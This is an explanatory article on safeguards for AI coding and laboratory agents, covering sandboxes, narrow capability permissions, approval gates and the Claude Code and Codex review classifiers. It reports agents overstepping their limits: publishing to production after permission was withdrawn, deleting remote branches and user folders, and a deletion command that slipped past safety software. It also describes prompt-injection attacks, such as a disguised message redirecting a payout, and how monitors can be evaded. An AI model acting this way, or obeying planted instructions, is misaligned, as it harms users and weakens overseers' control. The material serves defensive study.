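| Default state | Off | On |
| Native Windows | Not supported; commands run without a sandbox | Supported |
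| What it covers | Shell commands and the processes they start | Local commands and the processes they start |
| What has separate controls or none | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks, control of the screen | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and screen control |
| Where commands can write | Project, temporary folder and any added folders, except protected files | Project and temporary folders, except protected folders |
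| Git's records in the project | Mostly writable | Read-only |
| Network | Asks about each new host | Off |
| If the sandbox cannot enforce its rules | A missing component means that commands run unsandboxed, unless a setting forbids it | Refuses policies that the system cannot enforce |

Codex's defaults are stricter on nearly every row, but its handling of Git's records involves a trade-off. An agent in Claude Code can commit its work without leaving the sandbox, but a stray command can also destroy the project's history. Codex protects the history from sandboxed commands, so the agent needs approval to commit. If a user turns the network on in Codex without enabling the proxy, commands can connect to any host.

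The row on separate controls matters most for laboratories. MCP servers are programs that connect agents to other software and to instruments through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In Claude Code, a local MCP server runs with the user's full access, so the shell sandbox does not restrict a request to start a measurement. The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's file tools either. If it denies commands access to a file, the agent's reading tool may still open that file unless a permission rule blocks it. Cursor, another coding tool, had the opposite gap. According to a reply in the forum thread *Critical incident*, about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, Cursor's protection for external files limited the editing tools but not shell commands such as `rm`.

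Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone for unattended work. Users can run the whole of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox, which brings the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the boundary. But a server that controls an instrument must still be able to reach it. The sandbox can block the agent's other routes to the instrument, while checks along the permitted route have to control what the agent does with it.

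### Objections

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, object that a container or virtual machine confines useful effects along with destructive ones. Agents have to push code, query databases and start measurements, and users will quickly switch off a blanket restriction that prevents this. They also argue that a fixed boundary works poorly when the right decision depends on context. They observed Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file with a private key into a new project and then publish the project to GitHub. The user had asked for both steps, and neither would be suspicious alone.

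Defenders of sandboxing reply that a boundary can have a few narrow openings. OpenAI (2026) describes how its staff run Codex with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Certain harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox. Such openings answer the first part of the objection fairly well, provided they stay narrow. If a user exempts a command that runs a script in the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. The openings do not answer the second part of the objection, because a list of hosts cannot distinguish an ordinary upload to GitHub from one that contains a key.

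Setting up these openings takes work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, finds that Codex's three original modes suited solo developers but failed once a team wanted the agent to write to a build cache, stay out of files containing secrets and connect to a single host. Codex's newer profiles can express all of that, but their configuration language has about twenty kinds of entry. With Claude Code, Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, some command-line tools fail on macOS, and recent versions of Ubuntu may need an extra security profile before bubblewrap can start. A software company with administrators can do this setup once and distribute the settings to everyone, whereas approving actions one at a time never ends. A laboratory with one part-time programmer may find it easier to exempt whatever fails, although each exemption weakens the boundary.

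A sandbox is less vulnerable to links than a rule that only compares paths. If a link in the project leads to a folder outside it, the kernel follows the link and applies the rules for the real location, so a write through the link fails just as a direct write would. A sandbox would have protected the 48,218 files if the live folder had been outside its writable area. However, a command can still follow a link to read any file that the sandbox leaves readable.

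Shared folders are a bigger problem because someone has opened them on purpose. The deletion that The CyberSec Guru describes ran inside WSL2, a Linux virtual machine on Windows, and still reached the Windows files, which WSL2 makes available to Linux programs. A virtual machine does not protect files that are shared with it. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that changes an agent makes in a directly shared project appear on the host immediately. These can include changes to build files and Git hooks that the user later runs outside the sandbox. Docker recommends reviewing them like code from an untrusted contributor. Giving the agent a copy of the project is safer because its changes don't reach the original until someone copies them back.

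Anthropic fully concedes the last objection, that an agent able to write to the project can damage it. Researchers can at least limit the damage. An agent that analyses an experiment rarely needs to change the raw data, so they can mount that folder read-only and give the agent a separate one for results. The analysis code usually has to stay writable, so the agent can still alter a threshold or drop a sample without changing anything outside the sandbox.

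## The case for narrow permissions that refuse by default

A sandbox has to allow access to whatever the task needs, and an agent with access to an instrument can misuse it. People who favour narrow permissions therefore want to limit what the agent can do with that access. They think an agent should start with no permissions and receive them separately for each task. Each permission should name what the agent may act on and expire when the task is due to finish. Software would then refuse every other request, whatever justification the agent gives.

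Narrow permissions are meant to prevent accidents like the PocketOS deletion. The token's owner had created it to make changes to web domains. If it had permitted only those changes, the deletion would have failed even though the agent guessed wrong about staging.

The best argument for narrow permissions that refuse by default is that people can work out the worst case before the agent starts. A researcher who permits 30 measurements of at most 10 microlitres each knows the agent cannot use more than 300 microlitres of sample. That limit holds even if the model misunderstands the task, goes beyond it or follows instructions that an attacker planted.

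### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that many users would share. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of such systems, describes the design. Each running program had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object, such as a section of memory, and specified what the program could do with it. Programs referred to objects by their position in this list, so a program could not refer to an object that was missing from it. A program could start another one beneath it, which began with an empty list. The parent could copy in only entries it held itself, and could remove them later. One use was debugging, because a faulty program under test could not destroy the user's files.

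The classic argument for capabilities is a story from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). About eleven years earlier, the timesharing company Tymshare had installed a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file there, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The directory also held the company's billing records, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

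The obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A check for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare later let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

Hardy traces the problem to the use of names. A file name identifies a file but carries no authority to write to it, so the operating system relied on whatever authority the compiler had. Hardy's alternative is for the user to give the compiler a capability, a token that identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no such token for it. Security researchers now use "confused deputy" for any program that someone induces to use its own authority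 on their behalf.

An LLM agent is more exposed than the compiler was, because any text it reads can influence what it requests. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested an agent that handles a merchant's payments. A message disguised as a routine finance update led it to change the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The agent was allowed to use the tool that changes payout accounts, but the attacker had chosen the account. Two inexpensive models each attempted the change in all ten of their trials.

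Mellafe Zuvic also examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic calls this control a "capability gate", a looser use of the term than Hardy's. By default, none of them checks whether the agent may use a tool with the particular values it supplies. A type check would accept the attacker's account number because its format is valid. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic offers one called ScopeGate. It refuses the payout because the account isn't on the merchant's list of verified accounts. That list has to come from outside the model, because if the agent could add to it, text that changed the request could change the list too.

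### A permission written field by field

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to measure 24 samples in one afternoon. The samples are in rows A to D, columns 1 to 6, of plate 7, which also holds a colleague's samples. A typed permission expresses what the researcher wants in fields that a program can compare with a request, whereas software cannot enforce an instruction like "measure my samples, carefully".

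| Field | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Identifier of an agent session | The session started for this task |
| Action | One entry from a fixed list | Measure |
| Target | Set of well identifiers | The 24 wells from A1 to D6 on plate 7 |
| Method | Identifier with a version number | One method, version 3 |
| Volume | Number in microlitres, with a range | Above 0 and at most 10 |
| Budget | Whole number | 30 measurements |
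| Expiry | Date and time | Today at 18:00 |

The gate allows a request only if every field matches:

holder = h₀, action = measure, well ∈ W, method = m₀, 0 < volume ≤ 10, remaining ≥ 1, time < 18:00

Here h₀ is the permitted session, W the set of 24 wells and m₀ the permitted method. The gate must also have written the request to the log. The budget allows six repeats, in case an injection fails. These are the results of some requests during the afternoon:

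| Request | Remaining before | Decision | Remaining after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05, well B3, 8 µL | 30 | Allow | 29 |
| 14:09, well D7, 8 µL | 29 | Refuse, wrong well | 29 |
| 14:12, well B4, 12 µL | 29 | Refuse, too much | 29 |
| 16:10, well C2, 8 µL, log down | 12 | Refuse, no record possible | 12 |
| 17:40, wells A5 and A6 at the same moment, 8 µL each | 1 | Allow one, refuse the other | 0 |

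Well D7 is next to a permitted well and holds the colleague's sample. A permission for "plate 7" would have let the agent use up that sample.

The gate refuses the 12 µL request. If it reduced the volume to 10 µL instead, the agent might analyse the result as if the instrument had injected 12 µL.

The volume check also has to refuse by default. An early version of ScopeGate refused any payment above a ceiling and allowed the rest. It therefore let through a payment of NaN ("not a number"), a special computing value for which every greater-than comparison is false. Mellafe Zuvic fixed this by allowing an amount only if it is a finite number within the range.

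The request at 16:10 is harmless in itself, but the gate refuses it because otherwise the instrument would use a sample with no record of who asked for it. If the gate allowed such requests, an attacker could also disable the log first and act afterwards.

The permission limits each measurement and the number of measurements, but it still doesn't limit the total volume the agent takes from one well. Because software enforces only the limits that someone has written down, it would allow thirty injections of 10 µL from B3. These would use 300 µL, and the wells in the dye campaign held only 200 µL. Adding a field that limits the number of measurements per well, for example to two, would close this gap.

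### Checking and deducting in one step

The two requests at 17:40 can defeat a carelessly written gate. Suppose two copies of the gate's program each handle one request:

1. The copy handling A5 reads the budget and finds 1.
2. The copy handling A6 reads the budget and also finds 1.
3. Both requests pass the check, and each copy stores a new balance of 0.
4. The instrument makes two measurements, which brings the total to 31.

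The stored balance is 0, just as it would be if everything had worked, so checking it later would not reveal the error. The remedy is to make the check and the deduction one indivisible step, for example with a single database command:

`UPDATE permission SET remaining = remaining - 1 WHERE id = 7 AND remaining > 0`

The database locks the entry while it runs the command. The first request changes the entry. The second has to wait, and by then the balance is 0, so it changes nothing. The gate forwards a request only if its command changed an entry.

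The deduction from the budget has to come before the measurement. If the instrument then fails, it is safest to restore the budget only if the instrument confirms that it drew no sample. If a reply is lost, the agent may repeat a request that has already succeeded. For such actions, ScopeGate can require a key that identifies the request, which the trusted software around the model has to supply. A service that stores the key with the result can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result without measuring again.

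### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent often splits its work among sub-agents. If it asks one of them to measure row A, the sub-agent should receive authority over those six wells and nothing more. In general the child's scope must lie inside the parent's:

S(child) ⊆ S(parent)

As Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out, ordinary software can check this without calling a model.

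Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put the rule into practice with signed tokens. A child token must satisfy five conditions:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When an agent passes the token to a sub-agent, the action a and the resource r stay the same, while the budget b and the expiry time e can shrink but not grow. The number d limits how many more times the token can be passed on, and it falls at every step, so no chain can continue forever. The token works only for the named sub-agent and in the same session.

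These conditions require the resource to stay the same, so an agent with one token for all 24 wells of the plate couldn't pass on access to just row A. The researcher would have to issue a separate permission for each row.

The budget condition compares each sub-agent's budget only with its parent's. On its own, it would let an agent allowed 30 measurements create three sub-agents with 30 each, or 90 in total. To enforce the researcher's limit, the gate has to subtract each sub-agent's budget from its parent's or count every measurement on one shared counter.

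When a researcher withdraws the agent's permission in AgentCap, the sub-agents lose theirs too, because the gateway checks every link in the chain each time a token is used. A token's signature proves that the policy engine issued it but not that it is still valid, so the gateway also has to check an up-to-date list of withdrawn tokens.

### Approvals that cover something else or go stale

The permission for plate 7 covers many possible requests. Some systems also issue a token for one exact action, as the trapped-ion filter does for each script. Software computes a short digest of the complete request, and the component that carries out the request recomputes it. If the well is changed from B3 to B4, the digest differs and the token no longer works.

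Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, covering flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product went beyond what had been approved. For example, a user approved a command shown on screen, and the product ran it with arguments that the screen had not shown. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

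In the other five cases, the approval still stood after the facts behind it had changed. One user approved a script, and its contents changed before it ran. Similarly, in a laboratory, the gate might approve a measurement of well B3 at 17:50 and place the request in a queue. At 17:55 a technician swaps plate 7 for another. When the instrument reaches the request at 18:10, the permission has expired and B3 holds someone else's sample. A gate that checked only when the request arrived would have been right to approve it, but the instrument would still measure the wrong sample.

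Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that the component that makes the change should check the authority again, in the same indivisible step as the change. For the plate, the instrument's controller would check the plate's barcode, the expiry time and the exact request just before the needle moves. All the evidence has to belong to the same approval. Suppose an approval for an older version of a file is still in force, but the approval for the current version has been withdrawn. A program that checks each fact separately could combine the first approval's live status with the second's file version, and so accept a change that no valid approval covers.

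Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes themselves by giving five models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval or changed a condition partway through. The prompt told the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
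|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The stronger models respected a change when they were notified of it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for changes. In some runs without a signal, the model had no way to discover the change. In another test, the approval changed after the model's last turn but before the software acted, so the model couldn't have responded. LangChain's normal approval process carried out the action in all 28 of these cases, and a version with the extra check refused it in all 28.

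An agent can continue working after it is refused permission. In a coding test, someone withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. Without a check of the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production anyway in all 12 runs. With the check, they never published to production, and in 11 of the 12 runs they published to a staging environment instead, which their instructions allowed and for which they had separate permission.

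The check is harder to arrange when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that works once and expires soon. If someone withdraws the approval after that, an unused reservation still works until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes slow requests more likely to fail. In most of the timing tests, the system added less than a millisecond to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

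The check can also be too strict. In one test, 16 workers held approvals for the same version of the same target. The first change created a new version, so the other 15 failed. When each worker had its own target and ten seconds to act, all of them succeeded. The permission for plate 7 should depend on which plate is in the instrument, not on how full it is, because otherwise the first injection would invalidate the approvals for all later injections.

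### How well existing systems work

AgentCap uses most of these ideas. Its software sits between the agent and the tools and issues a signed token for each call. In its sample policy for a bank, a permission to send money is valid for one call within 30 seconds. The agent must first obtain permission to read the balance, and it must state a purpose from a short list. The model chooses which purpose to state, so its choice is not evidence of good faith. The recipient must appear in the user's instructions or another trusted source. An account number that appears only in a document the agent has read doesn't count. The software makes seven checks of this kind and issues a token only if the request passes them all.

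Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao evaluated AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks that test whether planted text can redirect an agent. Each attack rate comes from one run over about a thousand attacks. The drops in the last column come from far fewer tasks, 97 for AgentDojo and 51 for InjecAgent, none of which included attacks.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
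|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

This is a large improvement, and every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. But as the last column shows, some refusals stopped legitimate work even when there was no attack. Some of the remaining attacks were only meant to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The others used a tool-call argument or a source of text that the policy did not cover.

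AgentCap's developers wrote its policies from descriptions of the tools and the test tasks, an advantage most laboratories lack, though they froze the policies before the runs. In Progent, a rival system, GPT-4o completed only 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when it wrote the rules itself, compared with 78% under AgentCap. The rules it wrote often allowed only the values it had anticipated.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after a refusal, which could cause trouble in a laboratory. By default the score starts at 0.8, and one refusal multiplies it by 0.7, giving 0.56. Each normal call closes 1% of the gap to 1. The sample permission to send money requires a score of at least 0.8, so after one refusal an agent would need 79 normal calls before it could use that permission again. Three refusals in a row cut the agent off entirely. Most of the refusals in the dye campaign were duplicates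 or conflicts over the instrument, which a laboratory would not want to treat as signs of an attack.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) organises permissions around the things an agent acts on. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days, and permission for a month covers every day in it. When the agent makes a call, a function works out which permissions the call needs, and the system subtracts those the user has granted. It allows the call only if none remain. In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could neither read July nor add an event in June. The same permissions work in a web browser, where the system hides the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

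AC4A depends heavily on the functions that translate calls into permissions, and these can undo its default of refusing. Sharma and Grossman's sample calendar function infers the action from words in the call's name, such as "create" or "edit", and treats any other name as a request to read. A call named `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission. In the browser, parts of a page that no rule covers stay visible. A stricter design would refuse unclassified calls and hide unclassified page elements.

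Neither of these systems nor ScopeGate could express the whole permission for plate 7 as it stands.

| | AgentCap | AC4A | ScopeGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent acts on | One resource per permission | A hierarchy of resources | A list of allowed values |
| Limits on a number, such as a volume | None | Only by defining a new kind of resource for each limit | A ceiling on payments |
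| Number of uses | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Expiry | Yes | None; the user must remove the permission | None |
| Passing on to sub-agents | Yes, if the permission doesn't grow | Not covered | Not covered |
| Evidence | Two large sets of attacks | Two demonstrations | 48 prepared attacks and one adaptive attacker |

Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that the missing expiry is a risk, because an agent with permission to change one calendar event could later use that permission to delete another on the same day. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacker that could read its reasons for refusing. It also allowed all ten legitimate requests in its main test, but if it wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate requests, it would still have a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

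### The cost of refusing when a check fails

A fail-closed gate turns every fault in its own machinery into a refusal. Suppose a measurement depends on five services: the permission database, the clock, the log, the barcode reader and the instrument's status report. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available with probability

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

The gate will therefore refuse about 0.5% of valid requests. With n services that each work a fraction p of the time, the refused share is 1 − pⁿ, which is close to n(1 − p) when failures are rare. So each extra service this reliable adds about 0.1 percentage points.

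The refusals add up to about three and a half hours a month, which matters little for most work because the agent can usually try again later. They do more harm to an experiment that runs on a schedule. If a reaction needs a measurement every ten minutes, a half-hour fault leaves a gap in the data that no later measurement can fill. Running several checks on one reliable server reduces the number of things that can fail. Commands that make equipment safe, such as switching off a heater, should not have to wait for the log or the permission database.

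### When people write the rules too broadly

Narrow permissions only help if users write them, and most users of coding agents don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same because a Python program can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of active users who had given the agent almost unlimited permission could be nearly half or about a quarter.

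Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software to enforce them.

These figures are strong evidence against relying on each user to write good rules, but weaker evidence against narrow permissions. A standing rule for Python has no target, budget or expiry, so it lacks almost all the limits that a narrow permission would have. Software can also reject a rule that is too broad. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness sets aside rules that would allow arbitrary code and sends the commands they cover to a classifier instead.

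Narrow rules may be easier to write for laboratory work than for programming. A programmer can't list in advance every command that a repair will need, and a rule loose enough to allow them all will also allow harmful ones. A laboratory instrument accepts a limited set of actions, and a researcher usually knows the plate, the method and the volume before the experiment starts. But plans change during the day, as they did in the dye campaign, where the only way to raise the limit was to bypass the approval step. A laboratory that wants people to keep permissions narrow has to give them a quick, recorded way to widen a permission.

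## The case for judging each action before it runs

Advocates of judging every consequential action before it runs think fixed rules, however narrow, are not enough, because whether an action is in scope depends on context that no rule contains. As Anthropic points out, sending code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private and belongs to the user's team, but a leak if it is public. The Git command that discards all uncommitted changes is harmless if the agent made them but can destroy a day's work if the user did, and a rule that matches the command's text treats both cases alike.

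The judge can be a person or a second model. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a project. Local branches are on the user's own computer, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and deleted them. Before the deletion ran, a judge would have had to decide whether the request covered remote branches, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

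### What a person needs to see

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how 15 systems ask for approval. Most prompt the user for every command or every call to an outside service. Others, including Codex and Claude Code with its sandbox on, prompt only when a command needs to leave the sandbox.

A typical prompt contains little. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a harness for personal agents, it consists of the tool's name, the arguments and the agent's reason for the call. For the branches, that would be a line of Git and perhaps the words "removing stale branches", which are accurate but don't tell the user what they might lose. To decide, the user needs to know the exact action, its target, its effect and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the agent's pattern matches 14 branches:

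| The prompt should state | For the branch deletion |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete branches from the shared server |
| Target | The 14 branch names, with the author and last change of each |
| Effect | Three branches hold a colleague's work that exists nowhere else on the server |
| Reversibility | Nobody can count on recovering that work unless someone saves a copy first |

Software other than the agent should tell the approver what a command would do, because an agent that has misjudged the branches it is about to delete will describe them wrongly. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system that executes the command, reports what it did to the approver, and keeps the result if the approver allows it. Its approver is a model, but a person could use the same report. This works well for changes to local files, but it can't preview a remote deletion, because the server acts as soon as the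 request arrives. The harness would have to look up the branches' contents first.

Agents also write scripts that call several tools, and an approval prompt that mentions only "running a script" would not show which ones. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the finished code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses for a person's decision if it finds one. The person then decides based on the tools the code will use rather than on what the agent said it would do.

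Sometimes a question is better than a request for approval, because a user who is shown a list of 14 branch names may approve it without checking. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a gate that allows a call only when everything the user mentioned matches a definite item. "Old branches" would fail this test, so the agent would have to ask which branches the user meant. It also helps to let users edit a call's arguments before approving it, as LangChain does. The user could then remove the colleague's three branches and approve the other 11.

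### Making the approved action the one that runs

A good approval prompt doesn't help if the software then does something else, as several of the products in Santos-Grueiro's collection did. A digest of the complete request prevents the agent from changing it after approval, but the person must see the request that the digest covers. *Approval Laundering* (2026) summarises Weng's work on this problem for agents that control a web browser. In that work, the software extracts every security-relevant fact it can from the pending action and displays them through a channel separate from the agent's. Actions it can't classify are marked as high-risk or impossible to inspect. It also compares the action with the approved one field by field. A malicious web page therefore can't substitute its own harmless-looking confirmation box.

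*Approval Laundering* proposes a token for coding agents that ties each approval to an identity, a session, a tool, its arguments, a scope and an expiry time. These fields matter when a sub-agent tries to use an approval that the user gave to its parent, or when an agent tries to use an approval from the day before.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) handles approvals that take a while:

1. The software saves a snapshot of the pending call, including the tool, the arguments, the items they refer to and an assessment of the risk.
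2. It sends the request to whoever must approve it. The agent can work on something else in the meantime.
3. If they approve, the software carries out the call from the snapshot, so nothing in the request can have changed.
4. If they refuse, it gives the agent their reasons.

The snapshot lists the 14 branch names, not just the pattern, so a fifteenth branch that matches the pattern an hour later won't be deleted. But a colleague could still add work to one of the 14 while the request is pending. The approval should therefore also record the latest commit on each branch, so that Git can delete a branch only if it is still at that commit.

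An agent might also avoid a prompt by delegating the deletion to a sub-agent with looser rules. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) rules this out with a simple condition. If hᵢ is 1 when the rules for agent i require approval for an action and 0 otherwise, the requirement for the whole chain is

h = h₁ ∨ h₂ ∨ … ∨ hₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so one agent in the chain that needs approval is enough to require it for all of them.

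### When to ask two people

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include separation of privilege, the idea that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. Requiring two people to approve every action would be too burdensome, but a second approval makes sense when an action is hard to undo and the person who set the task can't speak for everyone it affects. The user can say whether they meant to include the remote branches, but only the colleague knows whether anyone still needs the work on those three branches. The same is true of the colleague's sample in well D7.

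When an action needs two approvers, the second should know something that the first doesn't. If two reviewers with the same knowledge each miss one dangerous request in five, both will miss only one in 25, provided their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes won't be independent if they read the same poor prompt, or if the second reviewer sees that the first has already said yes. The agent can't be one of the two approvers. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from approving its own pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and from merging one that no human has approved.

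### Approving a plan and approving a step

A person can also approve the agent's plan at the start. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, in which the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then presents a plan before it edits anything. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, send it back or approve it. A user who approves it also chooses whether to review each edit or switch to auto mode.

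Users seem to give plans more attention than single actions, since they reject plans far more often, although some rejections must come from people who want a different approach. A plan to "delete remote branches with no changes for 90 days" would let the user object to the word "remote" before the agent had done anything. But the plan wouldn't list the branches, and the user might not remember that a colleague had left unfinished work on one. So for actions that people can't undo, it is worth approving both the plan and the final list. In the dye campaign, a researcher similarly approved the limits once, and software checked every injection against them.

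### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

The other version of this view gives the decision to a second model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, argues for keeping this model separate from the agent. Developers optimise the agent to complete the user's task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

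Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic launched it in March 2026, and it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Most edits inside the project skip the classifier. Edits to files that could change the agent's own controls or run code later, such as Claude Code's settings and Git's hooks, go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. When Claude Code recognises an attempt to delete the home directory or the whole project, it normally asks the user instead of the classifier. In a terminal, it refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

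As Anthropic described the design at launch, the classifier works in two stages. The first stage, which is instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer without reasoning. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons through the same material step by step. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

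The classifier's prompt is a template with three parts that users can adapt. One part lists the repositories, services and other infrastructure that count as trusted, another lists what to block, and a third lists exceptions. The classifier checks an action against the block rules, then the exceptions and then the user's intent. At launch there were just over twenty block rules, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
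- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown repository
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

Anthropic has since added many more. One covers a recursive forced deletion whose target is a variable that the classifier can't resolve. A command of this kind got past the safety software in the case The CyberSec Guru describes. Another covers disabling a test that protects a security feature. Sending data to an outside party is now in a category that the user can't approve within auto mode.

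The instructions about intent are strict. Whatever the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order. The branch request would go through auto mode roughly like this:

1. The agent lists the remote branches. This changes nothing, so it needs no check.
2. The agent requests the deletion. None of the user's rules covers it, so it goes to the classifier.
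3. The first stage flags it as destructive.
4. The second stage finds a matching block rule, probably the one against deleting something lasting that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. No exception applies.
5. The user's message doesn't mention remote branches or name any branch, so it doesn't authorise the deletion. The classifier blocks the command.
6. The agent learns which rule it broke. It can tidy the local branches, if the user's request covers those, or ask what the user meant.

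The user can then approve the deletion in the conversation, but the message has to be specific. According to Anthropic, permission to "force-push", which overwrites a branch's history on the server, is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The user can also set a boundary, such as "don't touch the server", which applies until they lift it. However, the classifier finds these boundaries by rereading the conversation each time, so a boundary is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. A deny rule in the settings is more reliable.

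### Why the classifier doesn't get the agent's explanations

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It leaves out everything the agent wrote to the user and nearly all the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's text from the classifier's input because it could lead the classifier to approve an action, for instance if the agent writes that a branch is "definitely agent-owned". It removes tool results because they are where an attacker's instructions would be. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to a website, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the post. Before the agent reads a tool result, a separate check scans it and adds a warning if it finds what look like planted instructions.

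Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out the results can deprive the classifier of facts it needs. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Without the results, a classifier can't determine where the job's name came from or who owns the job. For the branches, it would have the names only if the agent had written them into the command, and it would have no evidence that three of them held a colleague's work. Anthropic has had trusted software supply some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the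 answer to the classifier. Users can also attach their own facts to a tool's results, so a laboratory could supply the owner of each sample.

### Sub-agents and repeated refusals

A sub-agent treats the main agent's instructions as its user's request, so a task the user never asked for would look fully authorised within the sub-agent. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. It then checks each of the sub-agent's actions as usual. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, in case something it read redirected it. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, with a warning at the top. The warning can stop the main agent from relying on bad work, but it can't undo the sub-agent's actions.

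A refusal doesn't end the session, because the agent can usually find another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and users can't change these limits. If no user is there to ask, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. The original design ended the session in that case, which was safer if an agent kept looking for a way around the block. Auto mode also refuses an action if the classifier gives no usable answer, so it is fail-closed in this respect.

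### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's equivalent starts from a sandbox that by default blocks network access and changes to Git's records. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that reviews requests to go beyond such limits, as well as calls to outside tools that require approval. It doesn't review actions the sandbox already allows. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, only 720 reached the reviewer.

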